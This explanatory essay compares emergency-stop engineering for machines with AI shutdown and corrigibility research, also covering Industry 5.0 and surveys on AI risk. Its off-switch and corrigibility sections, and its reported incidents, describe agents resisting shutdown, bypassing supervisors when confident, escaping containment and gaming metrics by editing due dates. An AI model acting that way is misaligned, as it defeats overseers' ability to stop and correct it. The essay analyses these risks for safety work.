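The test should also cover what happens after the supervisor finds an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, including the harm that people cause when they intervene. A supervisor who rejects every schedule would catch all 50 errors but stop the workshop's production. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends checking whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, authority and protection. In the factory, protection could mean not blaming the supervisor when rejecting a schedule makes an order late.

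## Stopping a machine and stopping an AI agent

A night supervisor who has lost track of what the rescheduling agent is doing can still stop the machines. Each one has a red emergency stop button that anyone may press, including a visitor who knows nothing about metalworking.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** immediately removes power from the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine.
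- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that keeps its power might start moving again. Category 1 can be faster. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for a minute after losing power, but its motor could brake it in a few seconds.

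In a typical category 0 design, pressing the button interrupts the current that holds two heavy switches closed. Springs then open the switches, and the motors lose power even if one switch has welded shut. A broken wire, which is a common fault, also interrupts the current, so it stops the machine instead of leaving it unprotected. In a category 1 design, a separate timer gives the motors a few seconds to brake, then cuts the power whether or not they have stopped. Both designs work without the machine's main controller, which may have crashed or be running code that an AI agent wrote.

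The aim of stopping a machine is to reach a safe state, in which it can't hurt anyone and can remain until somebody has dealt with the problem. A lathe is in its safe state when it is standing still with the power off. A safe state has the same role as a safety filter's fallback policy.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Suppose a robot arm uses an electromagnet to hold a 40-kilogram shaft 1.5 metres above the floor. If the emergency stop cuts all power, the shaft falls for 0.55 seconds and lands at 5.4 metres per second. To avoid this, designers can use springs to hold a gripper closed and brakes that lock the arm when the power goes. But if the arm has pinned someone against a post, the brakes will keep them pinned, so people also need a way to move the arm without its motors.

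A chemical reactor is harder to stop because the reaction doesn't need electricity. Suppose that at 80 °C, with the cooling off, the reaction warms the contents by 2 degrees a minute, and that its rate doubles with every 10 degrees, a common rule of thumb. The temperature $T$ then rises at

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 2 \times 2^{(T-80)/10} \text{ degrees per minute}.$$

At a steady 2 degrees a minute, the contents would take 20 minutes to reach 120 °C, where the vessel might burst. Because the reaction speeds up, they take less than 7 minutes. This estimate ignores heat that escapes through the walls and ingredients that run out, but an emergency stop that turned off the cooling pump could still cause an accident. In the reactor's safe state, the cooling is on, the feed of ingredients is off and the stirrer is probably running on backup power. Engineers therefore fit the feed valve with a spring that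 closes it when power fails, and the cooling valve with a spring that opens it.

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for the trade magazine *Automation World*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) considers robots that lose their authorisation in the middle of a job. A physical action can be left half done, unlike what programmers call an "atomic" operation, which happens either completely or not at all. Stopping a robot partway through can therefore create a new danger. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes losing authorisation from a fault or a hazard, since a safe action can still be unauthorised.

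Suppose the manager withdraws the rescheduling agent's permissions at 2:10, while a robot is lifting a shaft on the agent's orders. Nothing has broken and nobody is in danger, so an emergency stop would be the wrong response. The robot should probably put the shaft on the nearest rack and not pick up another. Somebody has to approve this way of stopping in advance. Existing standards for packaging machines (PackML) and batch processes (ISA-88) may already define suitable ways to stop, but Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that they cover every case.

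The article recommends withdrawing authority at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This can take many trials. If the robot is in an awkward position for 2 seconds of a 60-second cycle, each random test has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it there, so engineers need about 90 tests for a 95% chance of finding it there at least once. They should also record how long a withdrawal takes to reach the actuator.

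### Why a button may not be enough

All these designs assume that the machine will not interfere with the button. AI safety researchers doubt that this will hold for a capable agent with a goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and examines how hard that would be.

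Omohundro argued in 2008 that a robot is likely to need self-preservation as a means to whatever goal it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite this point in reply to people who argue that an AI system has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Russell put the point more briefly when he said that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose the rescheduling agent scores a point for each order that leaves on time, and 20 are due tonight. If the supervisor stops it after five orders, it scores 5. A plan that gets all 20 out on time and keeps the supervisor from stopping the agent scores 20, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick that one, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

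An engineer might point out that the agent can't unscrew a button or rewire a switch, and independent hardware does protect the path from the button to the motor. But the supervisor decides whether to press the button by looking at a screen, and the hardware doesn't protect the information on it, much of which the agent supplies.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for that person, but it is uncertain what the utility of its proposed action is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

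Suppose the rescheduling agent has an unusual plan for a rush order. According to its estimates, the plan is worth +10 to the factory with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A perfect judge would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so the options are worth

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{act:} \quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2\\
\text{switch off:} \quad & 0\\
\text{defer:} \quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.
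\end{aligned}$$

Deferring is worth 6 points more than the next best option. The agent gains from the off switch because it learns something about the plan from the supervisor's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad.

However, deferring helps the agent only if the human's choice carries information. If the supervisor decided by tossing a coin, deferring would have an expected value of −1 (half of −2), and the agent would do better to switch itself off. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing from a switch that lightning might trip at random.

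Real supervisors fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a coin. Let the supervisor make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.4 \times (-20) \times e = 6 - 14e.$$

With 10% errors this is 4.6, and with 30% it is 1.8. Above about 43% it is negative, and the agent switches itself off. That may be annoying, but it is hardly dangerous. The more worrying cases come from a more confident agent:

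| Probability that the plan is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain vanishes | What the agent does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | Acts without asking |

When the agent is certain, it gains nothing from asking even a perfect judge, and it loses by asking anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a more realistic model, where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This pattern conflicts with how companies delegate work. After thousands of approved schedules, an agent might reasonably be 99% sure of the next one and expect to lose by asking, because studies of human supervision suggest that few reviewers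 have error rates below 2%.

The percentages are also only the agent's estimates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the assumption that they are accurate by adding a first move in which "Nature" draws the action's value from the probability distribution that the robot believes. Actual plans needn't follow that distribution. If 40% of the agent's unusual plans are bad but it estimates 1%, it will bypass a supervisor who errs 5% of the time, and the factory will lose an average of 2 points per plan. Uncertainty helps only if the agent has roughly the right amount of it, and people most need to stop an agent whose estimates are badly wrong.

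The game also differs from engineering practice on who should be able to stop a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. In a factory, even a visitor who knows nothing about the machine can press the emergency stop. Engineers accept many needless stops in exchange for a button that always works, because a needless stop usually loses a few minutes of production, while somebody may lose a hand if the machine can't be stopped. An agent that weighed each press by the competence of the person pressing would not meet their requirement.

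Developers also do not normally give a language model an explicit probability distribution over what people want. The theorem describes an incentive that a suitable objective would create, but training has to produce that objective first.

### Corrigibility

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues, who brought the term into the field in 2015, wrote that a corrigible system should also not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair its safety mechanisms or at least report when they break, and should make sure that any new system it creates is corrigible too. The last condition matters for an agent that can start other agents, because stopping the first agent may leave the others running.

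One approach is to reward the agent for being stopped. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing the night's orders, or a bonus if the supervisor presses the button first. If the bonus is 8, the agent does better by preventing the press, and if it is 12, the agent does better by provoking one, perhaps with an alarming schedule. A bonus of exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent, so it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to report a broken button if that takes any effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report a similar result from the 2015 paper, in which the robot is at best indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

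It isn't always clear what a corrigible agent should do. *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (Harms, 2026) considers an agent that sees the death of its principal, the person whose instructions it follows. Harms used to think the agent should leave a note, finish any order in progress and shut down. He now thinks it should stop acting on the world but keep listening and thinking, because people can correct a mistake more easily if the agent can still hear them. An engineer might see the earlier answer as something like a category 1 stop and the newer one as something like category 2. The standard doesn't accept category 2 for emergencies, and someone who distrusts the agent would probably object to the newer answer for similar reasons.

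In tests, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism that would have kept them from finishing a task. How often they did this varied greatly with the model and its instructions.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft do

OpenAI found out in September 2026 that an automatic stop can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. A functional safety engineer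 would want to know when anyone had last tested the shutdown, as they would with the furnace cut-off.

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To end a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more computation, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from stored copies of permissions.

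An engineer would approve of much of this. Stopping the model doesn't require its cooperation, since it can't produce anything without computation. If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests, much as a broken wire stops a lathe. The system covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's frontier models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

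A 35-second halt would be far too slow for a press, but it adds little to the delay in this kind of incident. If one had followed the acknowledgement in September, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem and acknowledging the alert, so OpenAI would gain more from faster detection than from an instant halt.

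The halt is closest to a category 0 stop, because it cuts the model off at whatever point it has reached. This is usually harmless in a sealed research environment, where the worst result may be a half-written file. It would be more harmful if a rescheduling agent had just taken jobs off one machine and not yet assigned them to another.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had set up a team in 2025 to build what its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls "humanist" superintelligence. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes the intended systems as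 subordinate and controllable.

OpenAI's halt doesn't require the model to be corrigible, whereas Microsoft's code explicitly calls for corrigibility. Engineers will generally trust the halt more because anyone can test whether it works. But it can stop only jobs running on OpenAI's computers. If a model can indirectly get around a control, its disposition may be the only remaining protection. Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training, so there is no evidence yet about whether models trained on it would comply. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

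### A safe state for software on many systems

Suppose by 2:10 the rescheduling agent has ordered steel from a supplier, emailed a customer a new delivery date, and had machine 4 taken out of service. Halting the model reverses none of this. *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen* (Bartak, 2026) separates four things people may mean by stopping such an agent: cancelling the current request, preventing later steps, restoring what has changed, and compensating for what can't be restored.

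The steel order probably needs compensation, such as a cancellation fee. If it is unclear whether the email went out, Bartak would record that uncertainty, check with the sending service and block any automatic resend. Someone can put machine 4 back into service, but a technician may have begun working inside it since the agent made its change. Bartak warns that a restore must check, at the moment it writes to the record, that nobody else has changed it since, because otherwise the restore can erase their work. Restoring machine 4 could also injure the technician, unless they have locked the machine's power off.

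Even a single program can't always stop at once. *Cancelation Terminology* (matklad, 2026) gives the example of a program encrypting a block of memory when its user leaves. If the system released that memory immediately, another task might start using it while the encryption was still running. The program therefore has to finish a small piece of work before it checks for a stop request, and whoever made the request has to wait.

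An orderly stop takes time and needs something to carry it out. The agent has the most information about what it has left half-finished, so it should usually do the work if the manager only wants to replace it with a newer version. If the manager suspects that it has been falsifying records, letting it tidy up is a bad idea. The timer in a category 1 stop solves the same problem for a machine. It lets the motors do the braking but cuts their power after a set time, even if they have failed to brake. Similarly, the factory could have conventional software log each of the agent's actions, along with an approved way to undo or compensate for it. The factory could then revoke the agent's access at once and leave the cleanup to that software and the night supervisor.

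This works only for actions and copies that someone has listed. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running and a stop command has a 99% chance of reaching each one, independently of the others. About ten will keep running. To have a 95% chance of stopping all of them, the command would need about a 99.995% chance of reaching each copy. Ten leftover copies of a scheduling program are a nuisance, but if each copy could start another every hour, there would be more than 1,000 again after seven hours.

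The people whose systems an AI agent reaches can sometimes stop it themselves. Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026) reproduces an abstract by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, that discusses a case from the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

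The other stop resulted from an export-control order. On 12 June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A factory whose scheduling agent ran on one of them would have had to fall back on its dispatching rule that night. A widely used model is therefore in a safe state only if its customers can manage without it, just as the reactor is in a safe state only if its cooling pump still runs.

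Cutting the electricity is the most drastic option. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and lawfully if an AI system escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find the hardware. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when two recent events cut them off from the grid. For a moderately dangerous system on known hardware, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is more realistic if the companies don't act voluntarily, and they call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best.

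They add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. One US bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a kill switch for a model that is out of control and poses a serious threat. According to CPO Magazine, a developer that failed to shut down such a model when required could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The fine gives developers a strong reason to build and test a way of stopping their models, but it won't help them find a copy running on somebody else's computers.

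## What "human-centric" and "aligned" protect

A way to stop an AI agent is useful only if somebody sees a reason to use it, and what counts as a reason depends on what people want to protect. In European industrial policy, "human-centric" systems are those that are good for the people who work with them. AI safety researchers call a system "aligned" if its goals and behaviour match what people intend. An agent can be aligned in at least some senses without being human-centric.

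### What the European Commission asks for

According to the European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021), a human-centric approach "puts core human needs and interests at the heart of the production process". Companies should adapt technology to their workers instead of expecting workers to keep adapting to it. They should see workers as an investment rather than a cost, and involve them closely in designing and introducing robots and AI. New technology must not put workers' privacy, autonomy or dignity at risk, and workers should be able to get an explanation of an algorithm's decision. The report doesn't distinguish between blue-collar and white-collar workers, so this approach also covers the planners in the metal-parts factory.

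The most concrete aim is physical safety. The EU recorded 3.3 million non-fatal accidents and more than 3,500 deaths at work in 2017. The Commission argues that robots could take over many of the dangerous tasks. It also wants companies to take mental health as seriously as physical health.

The report is less clear about skill. It calls on companies to train people and acknowledges that some skills will become obsolete. It also suggests making technology so intuitive that workers need no specific skills to use it. This would help a newcomer, but a planner with twenty years' experience might reasonably see it as a threat.

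The European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) extends the idea from technology to the way companies are organised. Its goals include creativity and work-life balance for individuals, productivity and staff retention for companies, and sustainable development for society. The list is so long that almost any improvement to a factory advances at least one goal.

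### What companies and researchers do about it

For the roadmap, researchers asked manufacturers which human-centric aspects they had considered when buying new technology. Of 77 companies, 88% had considered workers' safety, ergonomics or wellbeing. Only 47% had considered making jobs richer, and 40% had considered ethical aspects such as people's control over decisions. The survey also counted "automating tasks and creating efficiency" as human-centric, and 82% chose it, though a factory that replaced its planners to save money could have chosen it too.

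Workers had more protection than influence over decisions. About half of the companies in the survey had a suggestion scheme, but only about a quarter gave workers a large direct part in decisions. These figures may be too high because the companies reported them, not their workers. The roadmap's search for human-centric start-ups in the EU showed a similar emphasis on the body. It found 28 that worked on robotics and about 25 on wearable devices such as exoskeletons, but only two on AI and data science.

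Research on factory systems has a similar gap. Pereira and colleagues report that scheduling models usually treat a worker as a resource with a fixed speed, ignoring fatigue. One project they describe used video to find the most physically stressful tasks and gave them to robots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%. But it used recordings of a single operator and produced a fixed redesign, so it couldn't adjust when someone was tired on a particular day. Another project predicted fatigue from sensors on 43 factory workers, but its models performed much worse on demographic groups that weren't in the training data. Workers almost never took part in decisions about how such systems changed their tasks.

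*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centric work. Of these, 87 dealt with psychosocial outcomes such as wellbeing, 14 with who has the authority to decide, and 4 with how to divide tasks between people and AI. A planner will therefore find little research on how to keep some influence over the schedule.

### Is it a slogan?

Espinal Maya calls the concept "operationally vacuous" because companies can't measure it or tell whether they have achieved it. In *Defining Human-centredness*, Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026) found no definition in 60 of the 72 papers they reviewed. They had selected papers in which a word like "define" appeared within ten words of "human-centred", so definitions are probably even rarer in the wider literature. The roadmap itself acknowledges that none of the documents its researchers examined had a precise definition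 or metrics.

This is a practical problem for engineers, because an assessor can check whether a furnace cut-off meets its safety integrity level but has no way to check a phrase like "the heart of the production process". Goals with a number attached also tend to take priority over goals without one. The factory manager sees the count of late orders every morning but may never see a figure for the planners' skill. Merchán-Cruz, Gabelaia and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Trust by Design* that the drive for productivity often overshadows human-centric aims.

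Dhondt (2025) defends Industry 5.0 as a political departure from earlier programmes. He argues that much thinking about Industry 4.0 remained tied to mass production, which limited the use of workers' knowledge in developing technology. A political programme can be useful before anyone has agreed on metrics, because it influences which research gets funding. But people interviewed for the roadmap wanted companies to treat human-centricity as they treat climate protection, and human-centricity has no agreed measure comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

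The European Commission is working on measurement, and its *Industry 5.0* web page describes a self-assessment tool for companies that the Commission presented as a prototype in March 2026. The Commission's *Prototype I5.0 learning and assessment tool* (2025) describes the canvas behind this tool as a "visual sense-making framework". Such a framework may help a company discuss its practices, but an inspector could hardly enforce it.

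Espinal Maya goes further and proposes a 36-item questionnaire and a formal definition. Let $\phi$ be the factor by which AI multiplies workers' productivity, and let $W_1$ to $W_5$ measure the quality of five features of the workplace: the AI system's interface, workers' authority to decide, the division of tasks, opportunities to learn, and the psychosocial environment. The workplace is human-centric if

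$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial W_k} > 0 \quad \text{for every } k,$$

which means that improving any of the five would raise productivity.

This definition can be tested, at least in principle, but it changes what the word protects. If giving the planners more authority made the factory 1% less productive, the definition would provide no reason to do it. Espinal Maya accepts that the definition is "economic, not moral". Safety rules for presses, by contrast, don't require anyone to show that protecting an operator's fingers is profitable.

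### Aligned with whom?

"Aligned" has a different gap. The usual definition refers to what "people" intend without specifying which people. For the rescheduling agent, there are at least four possibilities:

| Aligned with | What the agent does | How this can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Gets the late orders in the database below 2%, as the words require | It edits the due dates |
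| Its user | Does what the manager meant | The manager wants help hiding unpaid overtime |
| Its developer | Follows the AI company's rules | The rules favour the company's own paid services |
| Humanity | Serves the interests of everyone it affects | People disagree about those interests and about who should weigh them |

Much technical research aims at something like the second row. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, calls an AI system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition does not require that the operator want something good. In a 2024 report on AI assistants, Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined alignment more broadly, as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They counted a system as misaligned if it unduly favoured one of them at another's expense.

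The planners are hard to place in this scheme. They use the agent's software every day, but the manager sets the agent's goals. If the manager is the user, the planners count only as a few members of society, and their interests may get very little weight.

### An agent that management likes

Suppose the factory has four planners. Management asks the agent for fewer late orders and less overtime, and gets both. Interlocks keep bad schedules from injuring anyone, and the agent doesn't falsify anything and stops when told to. The planners keep their jobs and salaries, but they spend their days accepting the agent's schedules. After two years they can no longer plan a difficult week by hand. When a machinist asks them to keep heavy jobs out of the last hours of the night shift, they say that the agent decides the schedule.

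The agent is aligned with its instructions and with the managers who gave them, and it breaks none of its developer's rules. Whether it is aligned with humanity is harder to judge. If we add up benefits and harms, getting parts to hundreds of customers on time may outweigh the boredom of four planners. Someone who believes people should have a say in changes to their work would object. Calling the agent "aligned" doesn't settle that disagreement.

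The result is mixed when judged by the Commission's aims. Nobody gets hurt, and the planners may be less stressed now that breakdowns no longer wake them at night. But they have lost skill and influence. The EESC, an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and civil society groups, warned that algorithmic control of production can "impoverish the creative contribution of human skills". Management could still call the project human-centric, because it considered safety and efficiency, two of the four aspects in the roadmap's survey.

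Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and Espinal Maya applies this distinction to AI. The planners still have formal authority because they may reject any schedule, but they have lost real authority because they can't tell which schedules to reject and couldn't produce better ones.

Merchán-Cruz and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override an AI system. This rate can fall because the planners have given up, just as the night supervisor's rejection rate can fall for the wrong reason. The factory would learn more by having the planners schedule an old week by hand every few months. If 8% of orders in these exercises were late before the factory used the agent and 15% are late now, the planners have lost skill, whatever the override rate is. The factory could set a limit on the share of late orders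 in these exercises, as it does for the dimensions of a part.

### When the coordinating work goes

Zhang argues that what happens to these planners could happen across manufacturing. Mechanisation displaced craft workers but created jobs for machine operators and supervisors. Later automation displaced operators, while the number of engineers, planners and supply-chain coordinators grew. Each time, new work appeared one level above the work that machines took over. AI agents target the coordinating work, and Zhang sees no obvious level above it within manufacturing.

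Zhang thinks coordinating jobs would remain, but the people in them would set goals for agents, handle unusual cases and audit decisions. Zhang also thinks people should keep this governing work even if AI could do it, because somebody has to be accountable. Nobody yet knows how to retrain a process engineer for it, or how many such jobs there would be.

Zhang also expects an effect on wages. Planners often earn more than they could elsewhere because they know their own factory well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that automation tends to target jobs with this kind of premium. They estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the increase in wage inequality between groups of US workers since 1980.

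One objection is that cheaper coordination may lead to more of it. If agents take over a share $s$ of the coordinating work while the total amount grows by a factor $m$, the work left for people is

$$(1-s)\,m$$

times what it was. If agents do 80% of the work, factories need five times as much coordination to keep the same number of people busy. If agents do 95%, they need twenty times as much. Zhang gives a reason to expect some growth, since factories increasingly make many product variants in small batches, which requires more decisions per product. Twentyfold growth seems much less likely, so the argument depends heavily on how much of the work agents can eventually do.

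People can also find work outside manufacturing, as many displaced factory workers have done, and Zhang's claim doesn't cover the rest of the economy. Some evidence from inside manufacturing is more hopeful. *Editorial for the Research topic* (Mentzas, Hribernik and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of Chinese manufacturing from 2011 to 2020 in which AI first reduced total employment and later increased it. But that was before language-model agents, and the workers most at risk were low-skilled, not planners. Zhang acknowledges that today's evidence shows only that the technology is of a type that could displace coordinators, not that it has.

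### Gradual disempowerment

Some AI safety researchers extend this worry from jobs to society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and four co-authors, January 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems become better or cheaper at these roles, competition pushes institutions to rely on them, which gives those institutions less reason to respond to people. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in others more likely. For example, a company that needs no workers can lobby for laws that workers oppose. People might eventually lose the ability to influence their future permanently, even if no AI system ever rebels.

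The metal-parts factory is a small example of the mechanism. Before the agent arrived, a strike by the planners would have caused late orders to pile up within days, so management had to listen to them. The planners have lost that power because the agent does its job well enough that hardly anyone would notice a strike now.

Better alignment with users would not prevent this, because every agent in this scenario may do exactly what its owner wants. Zhang is concerned mainly with wages, authority and growing dependence on a few companies that supply the models. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them, and most of the disagreement is about that claim.

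Retired people are a counterexample, since few of them work but they vote, own property and have considerable political influence. A defender of the argument can answer that their states still depend on other people's work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which often answer less to their citizens. But Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

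Other safety researchers reply that if AI systems are really aligned with their users, people can ask them for advice on protecting their interests, and a gradual process leaves time to act on it. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But advice helps less when people understand the problem and have no leverage. An AI adviser could tell the four planners exactly how they lost their influence, but the factory could still run without them.

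The argument is therefore more convincing about a single workplace than about humanity's permanent future, which depends on how voters, courts and governments respond over decades. It also has the same weakness as "human-centric", because there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have.

### Where the lists of harms meet

Both communities have reasons to care about the planners' skill. The Commission values it for the planners' sake, while safety researchers need people who can recognise a bad schedule and run the workshop after stopping the agent. Both communities also want decisions that people can understand. Zhang's concern about a few model suppliers overlaps with safety researchers' worries about concentrated power.

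However, the aims can conflict. A safety researcher may want to log every message between the agent and the staff, in case the agent is misleading someone. But the manager could use the same log to see how long each planner takes for lunch, and the Commission wants to protect workers' privacy.

The Commission's definition of human-centric also leaves out some of the worst harms. A chemical company's workers could be safe, skilled and closely involved in choosing its AI system. If a customer then used that system to design a poison, or the system copied itself to computers that nobody at the company controls, the company could still score well on every item about its workers. Misuse and human extinction are central concerns in AI safety, but a standard for good workplaces doesn't obviously cover them.

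AI safety research tends to overlook what happens inside a particular workplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses labour markets and human autonomy, but in terms of effects on society as a whole. A typical safety evaluation of the rescheduling agent would check whether it falsifies records or resists shutdown, which evaluators could do without speaking to any planners.

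## Why the two communities expect different dangers

Engineers who write about AI mostly expect it to fail at its tasks, while many AI safety researchers fear that it will become too capable to stop. But a few control engineers have warned about superintelligence for years, and some of the best-known critics of such warnings are computer scientists.

### What engineers have said in public

Béla Lipták, a control consultant, edits a standard handbook for instrument and automation engineers. In *Is artificial intelligence dangerous?* (Lipták, 2016), he asked why an AI system that can invent better cars couldn't also design smarter robots, improve its own software and gain superhuman intelligence. He worried less about AI in the wrong hands, because people had already survived tyrants and nuclear weapons. He therefore put more weight on the danger without precedent, although people often expect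 engineers to do the opposite.

Three years later, in Control Global's *Can we control robots?* (2019), Lipták described AI development as a control loop with mankind as the controller. A controller needs something to adjust, such as a valve, and Lipták chose workforce education, partly because he also wanted to prevent unemployment. He proposed a tax on digital gadgets to pay for it. An engineer reviewing this loop might ask for something that acts faster, since education takes years, and for a sensor that shows whether AI development is off target.

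Other engineers have been calmer. John Browne, who trained as an engineer and ran BP for 12 years, published *Don't Panic about AI* (Browne, 2019), whose summary line recommends making AI controllable and responsive to human needs. Mike Bacidore, editor in chief of the trade magazine *Control Design*, wrote *All hail the supreme intelligence*, a mostly joking column about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI system punishes people who didn't help create it. He ended by calling the column stupid. In the paper-industry outlet Nip Impressions, the engineer Pat Dixon wrote that he should consider the concerns sincerely because AI is part of his profession.

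Academic control theorists tend to write about nearer dangers. The abstract of Pappas' lecture, for example, is about unreliable or jailbroken models that control physical systems. This doesn't mean Pappas considers an AI takeover unlikely, since a lecture on safety filters doesn't have to cover that subject.

Beck's archive of columns by IEEE Control Systems Society presidents also includes two with suggestive titles, Edwin Chong's "The Control Problem" (April 2017) and Magnus Egerstedt's "Controls in the Age of AI?" (August 2023), in addition to Egerstedt's column on chatbots and Beck's own on safety. Titles are poor evidence of an author's views, especially when the two communities mean different things by "control".

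Nobody seems to have surveyed control, automation or manufacturing engineers about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The closest is a 2023 IEEE survey, in which 59% of respondents named overreliance on AI and potential inaccuracies as a top concern about its use in their organisations (IEEE Transmitter, 2023). The respondents were not specifically control engineers, and people asked about their own organisation are unlikely to bring up human extinction. Claims about what "engineers" believe therefore rest on a few people who chose to write about the subject.

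### What AI researchers have told surveys

There is much better evidence about AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about the worst outcomes in three ways:

| Outcome | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
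| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The third outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Its median estimate was still higher because each wording went to a different group, and mentioning loss of control probably gave people a concrete mechanism to imagine. A gap of five percentage points between two people's estimates may therefore mean very little.

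Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. But only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. If everyone who declined would have answered below 10%, the true share would be 6% to 8%. That assumption is extreme, but worried researchers may well have been more willing to respond. Models have also changed greatly since 2023.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their answers fell into two broad views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The first is close to how an automation engineer sees the rescheduling agent in the metal-parts factory. Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals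 would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading about the ideas makes people worry, or because worried people read more about them.

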